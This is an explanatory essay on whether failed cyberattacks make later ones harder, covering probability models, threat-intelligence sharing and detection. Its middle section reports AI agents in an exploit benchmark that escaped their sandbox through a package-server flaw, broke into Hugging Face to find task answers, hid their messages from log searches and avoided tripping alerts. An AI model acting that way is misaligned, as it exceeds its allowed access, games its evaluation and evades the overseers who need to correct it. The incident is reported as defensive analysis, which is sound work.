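# How failed attacks on some targets make attacks on others harder: detection, shared threat intelligence and the limits of retrying

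## Why attempts on different targets may not be independent

Attackers who break into computer systems for money or espionage usually try many targets. They send the same fraudulent e-mail to hundreds of companies, or scan the internet for every machine that runs a program with a known flaw. Such a series is called a campaign, and each try against one target is an attempt, whether or not it works. A failed attempt can make others harder, because it leaves traces and the company that fended it off may warn other companies. This is the usual objection to the common practice of treating attempts as independent tosses of a biased coin, where most fail but the attacker can keep tossing and needs only one success.

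The coin-tossing argument rests on a short calculation. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. If the attempts are independent, all $N$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p$ = 1% and $N$ = 500, that comes to 99.3%. The attacker reaches even odds at 69 targets and 95% at 299.

Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2013) applied this reasoning to phishing, the use of deceptive messages to make someone open a file, follow a link or give up a password. In data from a firm that sent phishing e-mails for hire, three e-mails gave a better than even chance of at least one click, and ten made a click almost certain. By the formula, this means more than a fifth of recipients clicked. Click rates in more recent tests are far lower. *2026 Verizon DBIR*, a summary of the 2026 edition by Ucar, the head of a security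 firm, gives a median of 1.4% for simulated phishing e-mails. At that rate, an attacker needs about 50 e-mails for an even chance of a click. As Verizon pointed out, a click leads to a break-in only if the machine has a flaw, the malware installs itself quietly, and it finds a way to contact the attacker. All this lowers $p$, but an attacker can compensate by increasing $N$.

The value of $p$ depends on the target's defences. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) gives a target $n$ defences, each with the same chance $q$ of failing, so an attempt gets past all of them with probability $q^n$. Two defences that each fail one time in ten produce the 1% above. Lohn considers many attempts on a single target, but the algebra is the same for one attempt on each of many targets. It assumes that the defences are independent of each other and that the attempts are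 too. An earlier version of the model, *Defense in Depth* (2019), states both assumptions explicitly.

Attempts are independent only if knowing how some turned out does not change the chance that another succeeds. Targets can differ in difficulty and still meet this condition. If target $i$ falls with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one success is $1-\prod(1-p_i)$, which is slightly higher when the probabilities differ than when they all equal the same average. Independence fails when the result on one target is linked to the result on another.

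*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between settings where an AI agent can restart after a failure and settings where failures affect later attempts. AI agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. An attacker guessing at a stolen, scrambled password on a private machine can restart as often as needed, and the machine is the same each time. A login page, by contrast, may lock the account after several wrong guesses. Where failures have such effects, the paper sets the number of tries to one. It treats a supply of identical copies as equivalent to a reset. The coin-tossing argument relies on this equivalence, because it treats 500 organisations as 500 copies of one machine. Each organisation may well be a fresh start when considered alone, but organisations buy the same products and talk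 to each other, so a failed attack on one can make attacks on others harder.

### One invented campaign, from the first target to the tenth

Suppose a criminal group wants to divert payments from 500 engineering firms. It rents a server, opens some e-mail accounts and registers a domain name one letter away from that of a well-known software supplier. The servers, addresses, domains and accounts a group uses are called its infrastructure. The group then writes an e-mail about an overdue invoice and attaches a file that installs malware. The malware looks up the domain and gets instructions from the server.

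At the first firm, an employee finds the invoice odd and forwards it to the security team. An analyst notes the sender's address, the domain, the server's internet address and the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. Each of these is an indicator of compromise (or "indicator"), a trace that identifies an attack. The analyst adds them to the firm's blocklist, the addresses, domains and files that its defensive systems automatically refuse.

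So far only the first firm is safer. The second and third firms receive the e-mail within the same hour, and nothing that happened at the first firm affects how they handle it. Their existing filters happen to stop it.

Meanwhile, the analyst posts the indicators to a forum run by firms in the industry, with a note on what the malware does. Information about attackers and their methods that defenders collect, buy or share is called threat intelligence. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US standards agency NIST, stresses the note as much as the indicators, since an address alone gives the recipient little basis for a decision.

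The fourth firm belongs to the forum and loads new indicators automatically, so its mail server refuses the e-mail. The fifth has never heard of the forum, but it pays for a service that filters domain lookups, and the company behind that service follows the forum. When an employee opens the attachment, the malware tries to look up its server's address and the filter blocks it. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023), a document from the body that writes the internet's technical standards, describes this arrangement and its main attraction, which is that it protects organisations that take no part in the sharing. The sixth firm has neither the forum nor the filter, so the attempt there has the original 1 in 100 chance of success, and it fails.

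The company that sold the domain suspends it after a complaint, before the e-mail reaches the seventh firm. This is a takedown, the removal or suspension of an attacker's domain, server or account by whoever controls it. It protects the seventh firm even if its defences are poor, because the malware can no longer contact the domain. The group's infrastructure is now burned, meaning that defenders have identified it and using it again risks detection or blocking.

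The group notices that no machine has contacted its server since the morning. It registers another domain, rents another server and recompiles the malware, which gives the file a new hash. The eighth firm has blocked every indicator from the forum, but none matches the new domain, server or file. The group's chance there is roughly 1% again, and the attempt fails for reasons unrelated to the others. The ninth firm has a security product that monitors how programs behave. Recompiling did not change how the malware behaves, and someone on the forum has described that behavior. At the tenth firm, staff have read a warning about fake invoices from that supplier, and the employee who would have opened the file deletes it.

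Ten failures in a row do not show whether the attempts were independent. Ten independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would all fail about 90% of the time, so an outsider who only counted results could not tell that anything connected these firms. The outsider would also need to know why each attempt failed. Spillover is the fall in an attacker's chance of success against the remaining targets that results from one failed attempt. The first attempt had this effect at some of the firms, but only after a delay. The sharing lag is the time between an attempt on one target and the moment other targets are protected by what defenders learned from it. This lag was perhaps an hour for the fourth firm, while the sixth firm never received that protection.

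### Three sources of dependence

Suppose the first three firms all bought their mail filter from the same supplier, and that filter stopped the e-mail each time. The first result is evidence about the next two, because a filter that recognises this malware in one place will probably recognise it elsewhere. The second firm's defences were already this good before the first attempt, but the attacker did not know it.

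Lohn describes the extreme case of dependence between repeated attempts on one target. Worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, repeat a single technique, so typically all their attempts on a given target fail or all succeed. The same logic applies to many targets protected by one product. If 500 firms relied entirely on the same filter, and it had a 1% chance of missing the malware, the chance of at least one break-in would be 1%, rather than the 99.3% it would be if the attempts were independent. But if the filter missed the malware, all 500 firms would be breached together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The expected number of break-ins is five in either case, so a shared defence can make any break-in less likely without making the average firm safer.

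Learning by defenders is different because it changes the targets. The first firm's actions made the fourth, fifth, ninth and tenth firms harder to break into than they had been that morning. In a phrase that Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security coined and Johnson and colleagues quote, "one organization's detection" becomes "another's prevention". In Paine's account, defenders must discover an indicator, assess it, share it and deploy it, and if any step fails, the other targets are no harder to break into than before. Johnson and colleagues illustrate such a failure with a hypothetical retailer that keeps the details of a breach to itself, after which several other retailers are breached by the same methods within weeks. Lohn's model omits this kind of learning. Lohn acknowledges the omission, noting that a password change or a patch after one intrusion would also stop other attackers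 who had found that password or flaw.

An attacker who is detected can also lose the use of a method. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model an attacker who has a resource, such as an exploit (a working method of using a software flaw to break in), and must decide when to use it. The resource's stealth, $S$, is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now. Its persistence, $P$, is the probability that it will still work then if the attacker holds it back. The difference $P-S$ is how much using the resource now reduces the chance that it will work in the next period. The coin-tossing argument in effect sets this difference to zero. Axelrod and Iliev set $S$ at half of $P$ in their worked example, purely for convenience, and note that both depend on how vigilant the target is.

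An attack can make later attacks on other targets harder if defenders discover it, whether or not it succeeds. A successful break-in that is discovered a week later can expose an exploit as thoroughly as a failed one, while a failed attempt that nobody examines exposes nothing. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) likewise argues that a failure does an attacker little harm unless it alerts defenders and reveals techniques or infrastructure. More attempts also give defenders more chances to discover the attacker, and some attackers delay parts of an operation to avoid exposing their techniques and infrastructure.

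These mechanisms call for different remedies. Faster reporting helps defenders learn and makes exposure more damaging to the attacker, but it doesn't fix a shared filter, whose strengths and weaknesses were there before the campaign began. An attacker can also buy a copy of the filter and test against it in private, learning what it misses without any visible failures. Wei and colleagues expect attackers to prepare this way wherever retries carry a high penalty, improving the attack offline and then trying it once.

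### The strong claim and the weak one

The objection that attempts on different targets are not independent has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a failure anywhere makes attacks harder everywhere. IACD, a US initiative on automating cyber defence, makes this kind of claim about Automated Indicator Sharing, a free US government service through which companies and federal agencies exchange threat indicators at machine speed. It says the result is that "adversaries can only use an attack once". In the weak version, a failure makes the remaining targets somewhat harder to attack, after a delay. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that runs the service, makes a claim of this weaker kind when it says that sharing will "limit the adversary's use of an attack method".

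Taken literally, the strong claim is wrong, because it requires someone to notice every attempt and the warning to reach every target before the attacker does. An attacker who sends all 500 e-mails in the same minute leaves no time for a warning. Even slow campaigns can go unseen. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average of 312 days before detection for attacks that use a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can exploit before the software's maker has issued a fix. They also cite the Conficker worm, which infected some 370,000 machines over more than two months without detection. The weak claim is much harder to deny, but "somewhat" and "after a delay" could describe a campaign that barely slows down or one that collapses in its first hour, depending on the size of the effect and the length of the delay.

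Sceptics can accept the weak claim and still think it makes little difference because, in their view, attackers replace what they lose faster than defenders share what they learn. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026), a game-theoretic paper, supports this expectation by arguing that attackers adapt in real time, while defenders must turn each discovery into a change that does not interrupt service or break other software. The paper is about companies that attack their own systems to find flaws, but defenders face the same obstacles when they act on a warning from outside. Attackers can also replace what they lose with very little effort or money. Paine notes that recompiling a file is enough to change its hash, and that the price of a new domain name now deters few attackers. A commentary in Security Magazine likewise argues that short-lived infrastructure makes indicators go stale quickly.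 If an attacker can rebuild in an afternoon and defenders take two days to share indicators, blocklists fill up with domains that the attacker has already abandoned.

Attackers also learn from failed attempts, so dependence between targets can help them. Lohn considers an extreme case in which each defence holds against the first probe and the attacker then knows for certain how to beat it. A target with $n$ defences then falls after $2n$ attempts. If other targets run the same products, some of that knowledge should carry over, so a failed attack on one firm would make the next firm easier to attack.

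Attackers who could easily rebuild after a block may not do so in practice. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, which draws on two million attack signatures, finds that attackers who strike the internet at large delay deploying new attacks, update their arsenal only occasionally, and pick the easiest additions. This is evidence against assuming that attackers rebuild after every block, at least for attack methods, which take more effort to replace than a domain. It is also evidence against the strong claim that one detection closes a method everywhere. Mass attackers can put off new work only while their old methods still succeed on enough targets, and if the strong claim were true, they would have to replace those methods constantly.

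How quickly defenders respond depends partly on their incentives to share information. Bono observes that recognising a campaign takes signals from many organisations' systems, and argues that companies will therefore underinvest in sharing, because most of the benefit goes to others. In the invented campaign, for example, the first firm was already safe when its analyst wrote the forum post, so the post mainly helped other firms.

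## How dependence limits the chance of any success

Simple algebra shows what determines whether spillover slows a campaign slightly or stops it almost entirely. Lohn's model of layered defences on a single target is a useful start because it covers detection and attackers who learn, as well as plain repeated attempts.

### Layered defences on one target

If a target has $n$ defences that each fail with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts gets past all of them is

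$$L = 1-(1-q^n)^N.$$

This is the coin-tossing formula with $p=q^n$. Lohn calls the arrangement a blockade because the defender needs only one defence to hold in each attempt. While $L$ is small, $N$ is roughly $L/q^n$, so each added defence multiplies the number of attempts the attacker needs by $1/q$. In one of the paper's examples, ten defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach in five attempts to one in a thousand. Seventeen more defences with the same failure rate would keep it there for five million attempts.

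In the delaying version, each defence only has to slow the attacker down. Each takes some time $\tau$ to overcome, and meanwhile defenders discover intruders at a rate $\lambda$. The attacker gets past one defence unnoticed with probability $e^{-\lambda\tau}$ and past all $n$ with probability $e^{-\lambda\tau n}$. If discovery takes as long on average as breaking a defence, $\lambda\tau=1$ and the attacker gets past each defence unnoticed 37% of the time. About 21 such defences are enough to keep the chance of any breach in a million attempts to one in a thousand, and 35 are enough for a trillion attempts.

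Relative speed matters more in this version than the number of attempts. An attacker who works twice as fast against unchanged defenders halves the exponent, and the target then needs twice as many defences. If both sides speed up equally, the exponent stays the same, but the attacker can make more attempts each month. Attackers don't fully control their speed, though. Lohn points out that phishers have to wait for people to read their mail, defenders can lock accounts or require human approval for risky actions, and many attackers go slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

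The third version gives the attacker a memory. Once an attacker has broken a defence, it stays broken for that attacker. A defence that fails with probability $q$ survives $(1-q)/q$ attempts on average before it gives way, so breaking all $n$ takes

$$N = \frac{n(1-q)}{q}$$

attempts. Two defences that each fail 2% of the time take 98. If one fails 1% of the time and the other 3%, the total rises to 131, so assuming equal defences understates the attacker's work.

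Every one of those attempts also gives defenders a chance $d$ to detect the attacker. If they do, they remove the attacker and repair everything that attacker had broken. The chance of going unnoticed throughout is $(1-d)^N$, which is close to $e^{-nd/q}$ when $d$ and $q$ are small. With $N_A$ separate attackers, the expected number who get through is about $N_A e^{-nd/q}$. Requiring this to be small and taking logarithms gives the paper's condition for a workable defence:

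$$\frac{nd}{q}-\ln N_A > 1.$$

For the risk to be acceptable in practice, the left side has to exceed 1 by more than a few.

The paper works through a case with 100,000 attackers, for which $\ln N_A$ is about 11.5. The target has 15 defences, each with a 5% chance of failing, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. Then $nd/q$ is 15 and the left side of the condition is 3.5. In the full calculation, an attacker needs 285 attempts on average and has about a 4.5 in ten million chance of making that many undetected. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 attackers succeeds is 4.4%. By Lohn's figures, doubling the number of defences or the detection rate cuts this chance to around $10^{-8}$. The number of attackers enters the condition only through its logarithm, so a modest improvement in defence offsets a very large increase in attacks.

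However, the 4.4% figure assumes that every attacker needs exactly the average number of attempts. In fact the number varies by luck, and the attackers who get through unnoticed are mostly those who needed few. If the chances of breaking a defence and of being noticed are both 5% per attempt, an attacker breaks it before being noticed with probability $q/(q+d(1-q))$, or 51%. Assuming the average number of attempts gives only 38%. Over 15 defences the difference compounds, so the expected number of successful attackers is about 4.5 instead of 0.045, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99%.

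The paper's general conclusion still holds after this correction. With 22 defences, the chance of a breach again falls below 5%, and the number of defences needed still grows only with the logarithm of the number of attackers. Doubling the detection rate still helps a great deal, but it reduces the 99% chance of a breach to about 1%, which is far above $10^{-8}$.

### What the model assumes about the defences

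All three versions still assume that defences fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that multiplying the defences' miss rates gives the wrong answer when this assumption is false.

*Defense in Depth*, the 2019 version of the model, shows how much the chance of success depends on whether defences fail independently. If ten defences each miss one attempt in ten and fail independently, one attempt in ten billion gets past them all. If instead an attempt that has beaten one defence has an even chance of beating the next, about one in 5,000 gets through.

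Littlewood and Strigini (2004) examined the same problem with methods from reliability engineering, where designers have long had to consider whether a backup will fail along with the part it backs up. This is hard to determine for security products because reviews usually give each product's detection rate without listing the attacks it missed. In *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, Boggs, Du and Stolfo built a system that took links from a feed of a million spam e-mails a day and opened them on deliberately vulnerable virtual machines. Whenever a machine became infected, the system stored the e-mail, web address, network traffic and malicious file together. The researchers could then test more than 40 products on the same attacks, including products that examine different data, such as spam filters and antivirus programs, and calculate how much each product added to the others.

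Lohn has not always been optimistic about layers either. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary of an op-ed by Lohn, describes defence in depth as breaking down against adaptive attackers who work at large scale.

### Adding spillover

The model overestimates attackers' chances because it ignores how the discovery of one attacker affects the others. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that such discoveries can help defenders trace attacks to their source and prevent later ones.

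*Defense in Depth* includes a factor for similarity between attackers, which makes each one more likely to fail where earlier ones have failed. But in that formula, the chance of success drops only once, after the first failure, and then stays constant. If it dropped from 1% to 0.5%, 500 attempts would still produce at least one success 92% of the time. With enough attempts, a success becomes nearly certain unless the chance per attempt keeps falling.

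The following model makes it do so. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and not a published result. The first attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and every failure multiplies the chance against the remaining targets by $1-r$, where $r$ is the spillover. After $k$ failures the next attempt succeeds with probability $p(1-r)^k$. If a success costs the attacker as much exposure as a failure, the expected number of successes in an endless campaign is

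$$p+p(1-r)+p(1-r)^2+\dots=\frac{p}{r}.$$

With $p$ = 1% and $r$ = 5%, the expected total number of successes is 0.2. The chance of at least one success can never exceed the expected number of successes, so it stays below 20% however long the attacker continues. The exact chance is 18%, compared with 99.3% for 500 independent attempts. The first 14 attempts contribute more than half of the expected total, and attempts after the 100th add almost nothing.

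The effect of spillover depends on its size relative to $p$. With $p$ initially at 1%, if each failure reduces the attacker's chance on the next attempt by 1% of its current value instead of 5%, an endless campaign has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the reduction is 0.1%, 500 attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success, which is hardly different from the chance with independent attempts. A spillover of 0.1% is therefore negligible at this value of $p$, but not when $p$ is much smaller.

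The same ratio appears in older published work. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) models a thief who uses one unreported flaw in a widely installed product to rob one victim after another. Each theft has some probability of exposing the flaw, after which the maker issues a patch and the thief can no longer use the flaw against any organisation that installs it. The thief's expected takings equal the expected profit from one theft divided by the probability of exposure, so doubling that probability halves the takings even if no one catches the thief. Axelrod and Iliev's model gives the same ratio when the stakes never change and the attacker doesn't discount the future. A resource with stealth $S$ is then worth the gain from one use divided by $1-S$.

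The loss comes all at once in the thief's case and gradually in the illustration, but this makes little difference to the result. If each failure has a 5% chance of ending the campaign and otherwise has no effect on later attempts, the chance of any success is 17% instead of 18%.

Schechter and Smith also conclude that sharing information can benefit the firm that does it, whereas Bono expects companies to share too little. A thief who robs a firm known for reporting what it finds risks losing future income, so a sensible thief robs that firm last or not at all. This only works if thieves can tell which firms share, and an attacker who sends the same e-mail to 500 addresses probably doesn't check.

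### Attempts made before the warning, and attackers who rebuild

So far each failure has protected the other targets immediately. Now suppose the warning takes effect only after the attacker has made another $m$ attempts. The first $m$ attempts keep their full chance, and the decline starts after that, so the expected number of successes is about

$$p\left(m+\frac{1}{r}\right).$$

With the same numbers as before, $1/r$ is 20, so a lag of 20 attempts doubles the expected total and raises the chance of any success to about a third. A lag of 500 attempts raises that chance to about 99.5%. The first 500 attempts alone give a 99.3% chance, so an attacker who launches them simultaneously gains little by continuing.

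The harm from a delayed warning depends on how many attempts the attacker makes before it arrives, which is the delay multiplied by the attacker's pace. A two-day delay does defenders little harm if the attacker tries five firms a day, since only ten attempts come before the warning. But cutting the delay from two days to two hours doesn't help against an attacker who tries 500 firms in a minute, because all 500 attempts would still come before the warning.

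Schechter and Smith treat this case separately, as parallel theft. They assume the patch comes too late to protect anyone, so they leave exposure of the flaw out of the calculation. The thief still faces a limit, because each extra victim adds to the risk of losing everything, either through arrest or because victims secure their machines before the thief has collected. If each victim adds one percentage point to that risk and all hold the same amount, the thief does best by stopping at about 50 victims. Many break-ins at once are also harder to hide than a few at a time, and an automated attack can't adapt to what it finds at each victim. This limit depends on the thief having to collect money afterwards, so it offers less protection against an attacker who gets what they want at the moment of the break-in.

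An attacker who replaces burned domains and malware can keep the chance of success per attempt from falling below some floor. The simple model also omits this, and lets the chance fall towards zero. Suppose the floor is 0.1%, a tenth of the original chance. The attacker reaches it after 45 failures, and later attempts are independent again, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 47% after 500 attempts and approaches certainty as the attempts continue.

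| Assumptions ($p$ = 1%) | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 63% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| Spillover of 5% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Spillover of 5%, lag of 100 attempts | 63% | 70% | 70% |
| Spillover of 5%, floor of 0.1% | 21% | 47% | 99.4% |
| Spillover of 5%, lag of 100 attempts, floor of 0.1% | 63% | 78% | 99.8% |

The coin-tossing argument therefore still holds in the long run if the chance of success per attempt has any minimum above zero, but a lower minimum means more attempts. At 0.1% per attempt, the attacker needs about ten times as many as at 1%. How serious an obstacle that is depends on the number of available targets. Someone who will rob any company in the world can find 5,000, but a group that wants the designs of a particular kind of turbine may have only 30 firms to try.

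### Techniques that work everywhere or nowhere

If all the targets use the same filter, the outcomes of the attempts depend on each other even when no defender learns anything. Suppose the attacker has one technique that is equally likely to get past the filter at every target or at none. The chance of at least one success is then 50% whether the attacker tries one target or 500.

In a less extreme case, there is an even chance that the technique works on a random 2% of targets and an even chance that it works on none. The average chance of success per attempt is still 1%, as above, but the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is only 50%, compared with 99.3% if the attempts were independent.

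To the attacker this looks like spillover. After 100 failures, the probability that the technique works at all has dropped from 50% to 12%, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds has dropped from 1% to 0.23%. A record of failures and successes can't show whether defenders were warned or the technique never worked, because in both cases the next attempt looks less likely to succeed after each failure. Launching every attempt at once gets ahead of the warnings but doesn't help if the technique never worked. Switching to an unrelated technique does help, because it has its own 50% chance of working, and with seven such techniques there is a 99.2% chance that at least one works. So it matters whether AI agents can produce attempts that really differ from each other.

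Insurers have separate names for these kinds of dependence. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) distinguishes idiosyncratic risks, which strike one policyholder independently of others, from systematic risks, which come from a weakness many firms share, such as common software, and systemic risks, which spread by contagion from one firm to another. The all-or-none technique is a systematic risk, which is bad for insurers because the claims arrive together. *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Bohme and Kataria, 2006) addresses the high correlation of failures from worms and viruses as a major impediment to the business. Such correlation also hurts an attacker who needs only one success, because more campaigns end without any.

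### The quantities to measure

Replacing the invented numbers with real ones requires several measurements. Spillover depends first on detection, which is how often someone notices a failed attempt, works out what it was and reports it. If that happens to one failure in ten, and each report protects half of the remaining targets, then each failure protects an average of 5% of them, which is the spillover used above.

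That calculation assumes each report protects a different random half of the firms. If warnings always go to the same half, because only those firms belong to a sharing group, the 250 firms outside the group keep their original 1% chance of being breached, however many warnings are sent. At least one of them is then breached 92% of the time. A measure of reach therefore has to include which targets never receive warnings, as well as how many receive each one.

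The sharing lag should be reported with the attacker's pace, since an attacker can make one attempt or 10,000 during an hour's delay. For replacement, the useful figures are how much an attacker spends on rebuilding and how much of the original chance of success this restores. An attacker who replaces everything defenders could recognise has a 1% chance on the next attempt, and an 18% chance of at least one success over a full campaign. Fifteen full campaigns, each with a complete rebuild, would have a 95% chance of at least one success, so the limit holds only if rebuilding costs enough to deter an attacker from running that many.

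When targets share defences, the relevant measurement is how often an attempt that beats one target also beats the next, and average detection rates don't show this.

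## Whether a failed attempt is noticed

A failed attempt protects other targets only if someone notices it. In the illustration of spillover, defenders noticed, understood and reported one failure in ten. That figure covers four steps inside the organisation under attack. The attempt must leave a record, a detection rule must raise an alert about that record, a person or program must judge that the alert concerns a real attack, and someone must recognise that the attack belongs to a campaign with other targets.

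Suppose 80% of failed attempts leave a usable record, and half of those that reach each of the three later steps get through it. Defenders would then report 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%, of failures. These shares are invented, but because they multiply, one weak step can greatly reduce the total even if the others work well. If analysts recognised only 5% of confirmed attacks as part of a campaign, instead of half, defenders would report 1% of failures and spillover would drop from 5% to 0.5%. An attacker who starts with a 1% chance of success per attempt would then have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in an endless campaign, up from 18%.

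### From a record to a warning

Some failed attacks leave almost no evidence. In the invented campaign, the employee at the tenth firm deleted the fake invoice without leaving any sign of an attack. The mail server logged it as a delivered message, like thousands of others that day.

If a failed attempt is recorded, either of two kinds of rule may turn the record into an alert. Signature rules compare activity with indicators and other known features of attacks. These rules work only if someone has seen the threat before and it is still recognisable, as Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point out in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They are therefore weakest at the start of a new campaign, when a warning would help the largest number of other targets.

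Anomaly rules flag departures from an organisation's normal activity, so they can catch new kinds of attack. But attacks are so rare among ordinary events that even an accurate rule produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an organisation logs a million events a day, 100 of them hostile, and its rule flags 99% of the hostile events and 1% of the harmless ones. The rule raises about 10,100 alerts, of which 99 are real. If the analysts have time for 200 alerts and pick them at random, they will see about two of the real ones. They can make the rule less sensitive, but then it will miss attacks that differ only slightly from normal activity.

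Analysts with a queue like that have good reason to leave blocked attacks until last. When a filter refuses an e-mail, it writes a line in a log that nobody at the firm needs to read. If the filter matched an indicator from a blocklist, other defenders lose little when the log goes unread, because they can get the same blocklist. But if it refused the message for some general reason, such as an unusual type of attachment, the attacker's new domain and file hash stay in the log. Only an investigation would uncover them, along with what the malware does and where it gets its instructions. Other firms may therefore learn less from a firm with excellent filters than from one where the malware ran.

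Even a thorough investigation covers only one organisation. The analyst at the first firm could analyse the malware in full and still not know whether it had also been sent to 499 other firms or to none.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended this. According to its technical report, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could write exploits, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out through flaws in Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages, and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the tasks. Both companies later published what they had recorded, and their accounts show which signals existed at the time and how people responded.

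Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, all part of one successful attempt on one target. SC Media's commentary *Why human-speed defense has failed* notes that most of these actions achieved nothing. The intrusion therefore contained thousands of small failures that someone could have noticed.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with discovering the break-in. The company uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in its security data, and it detected the break-in by correlating several signals. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a company blog post, summarizes the longer account that Hugging Face released on 27 July. It says that several monitoring systems produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were rated too low in severity and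 nobody connected them while the attack was under way. The two accounts can both be true if the correlation came late.

The dates suggest that it did. According to noze, 44% of the actions took place on Saturday 11 July, and the last took place on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face's list of fixes includes alerting that pages a responder within minutes of a serious signal, on any day of the week. Evidently the weekend's signals had not led to the on-call team being paged that quickly.

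Some of the evidence was also hard to read because the agents compressed and scrambled their messages. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after reproducing the key. The messages travelled through paste sites, public datasets and other services with good reputations, which a rule that looks for suspicious domains would ignore. The agents were also cautious with destructive cloud commands. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) noticed that they sent every such command in a mode that only simulates the result, which avoids causing an outage that would prompt an engineer to check the logs.

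An outage helped OpenAI discover that agents had taken over Artifactory. The company's first alert came on 27 June, before the agents had reached Hugging Face, when a monitoring tool detected a sweep of network ports. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline, and responders to the next alert found evidence that agents had taken over the service with administrator rights. OpenAI shut it down, closed the routes it knew of and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

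The two companies then investigated different parts of the same incident without knowing it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, another alert, about unusual use of identity services, prompted OpenAI to start a new investigation, which it did not at first connect with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that its own investigation had found the same account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

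Both companies had records and alerts, and the failures came mainly at the last two steps, judgement and recognition. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its responders had an innocent explanation, since the traffic came from the company's own hacking tests, and they might have worried more about a criminal's port sweep. But most organisations run harmless scanners and automated tools, and an analyst can mistake an attack for one of those.

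Investigating the attack took a lot of work even after it was discovered. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the attack log and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish analysing an attack from carrying one out, so the company switched to an open model on its own machines. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, describes many further actions by the attacking agents, which outside researchers uncovered using only evidence that had been public for about two months.

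### Hacking tests without defenders

The best-known measurements of AI hacking ability provide very little information about detection. Many come from cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent tries to break into one machine after another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has said that its ranges lack active defenders and do not penalise actions that would trigger alerts. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite the Institute's April 2026 finding that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could each complete a 32-step simulated intrusion, and note its caution that the result applies to small, weakly defended networks.

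On such a range, an agent that guesses 6,000 passwords scores the same as one that guesses six, provided both get in. The test estimates the chance of breaking in when nobody is watching. It doesn't estimate $d$, the chance in Lohn's model that defenders detect a given try, so it can't show how much failures would hurt the attacker.

ExploitGym gives some idea of how agents behave when failure has no penalty. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, yet OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents rarely gave up. That persistence is useful in a test, but against a real target it would give defenders much more activity to detect.

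In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added a defender to the range. The attacker was an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender ran either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own hardware. The defender could read logs, change passwords, add firewall rules and cut off machines. It also had a large information advantage because it knew the network and held the administrators' passwords, while the attacker had to discover everything.

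The first experiments used MHBench, an open-source range, and allowed an hour for each session. The attacker's goal was to collect flags, pieces of data planted on the target machines. With no defender, it took all 6 flags on a network of 6 machines and 20 of 30 on a network of 30. A defender guarding one machine made little difference on the larger network, where the attacker still took between 18 and 21 flags. When a defender ran on every machine, or one defender controlled all of them, the attacker took none.

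Those zeros are less informative than they look. On the larger network, the defenders set every machine to refuse incoming traffic, which made every server unreachable. They could do this without noticing anything, and a real company could not protect its web servers this way because its customers need to reach them.

A second set of experiments, more useful here, used two networks from CYBER RANGES, which runs exercises for military and government clients. One resembled a technology firm's network, and the other connected a healthcare provider to a government agency. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker.

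| Network | Defender | Machines taken over | Length of run | Time until detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology firm | None | 11 | 4 h 11 min | – |
| Technology firm | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12 h 9 min | about 2 hours |
| Technology firm | alias2-mini | 11 | 4 h 45 min | about 20 minutes |
| Healthcare and government | None | 16 | about 48 h in total | – |
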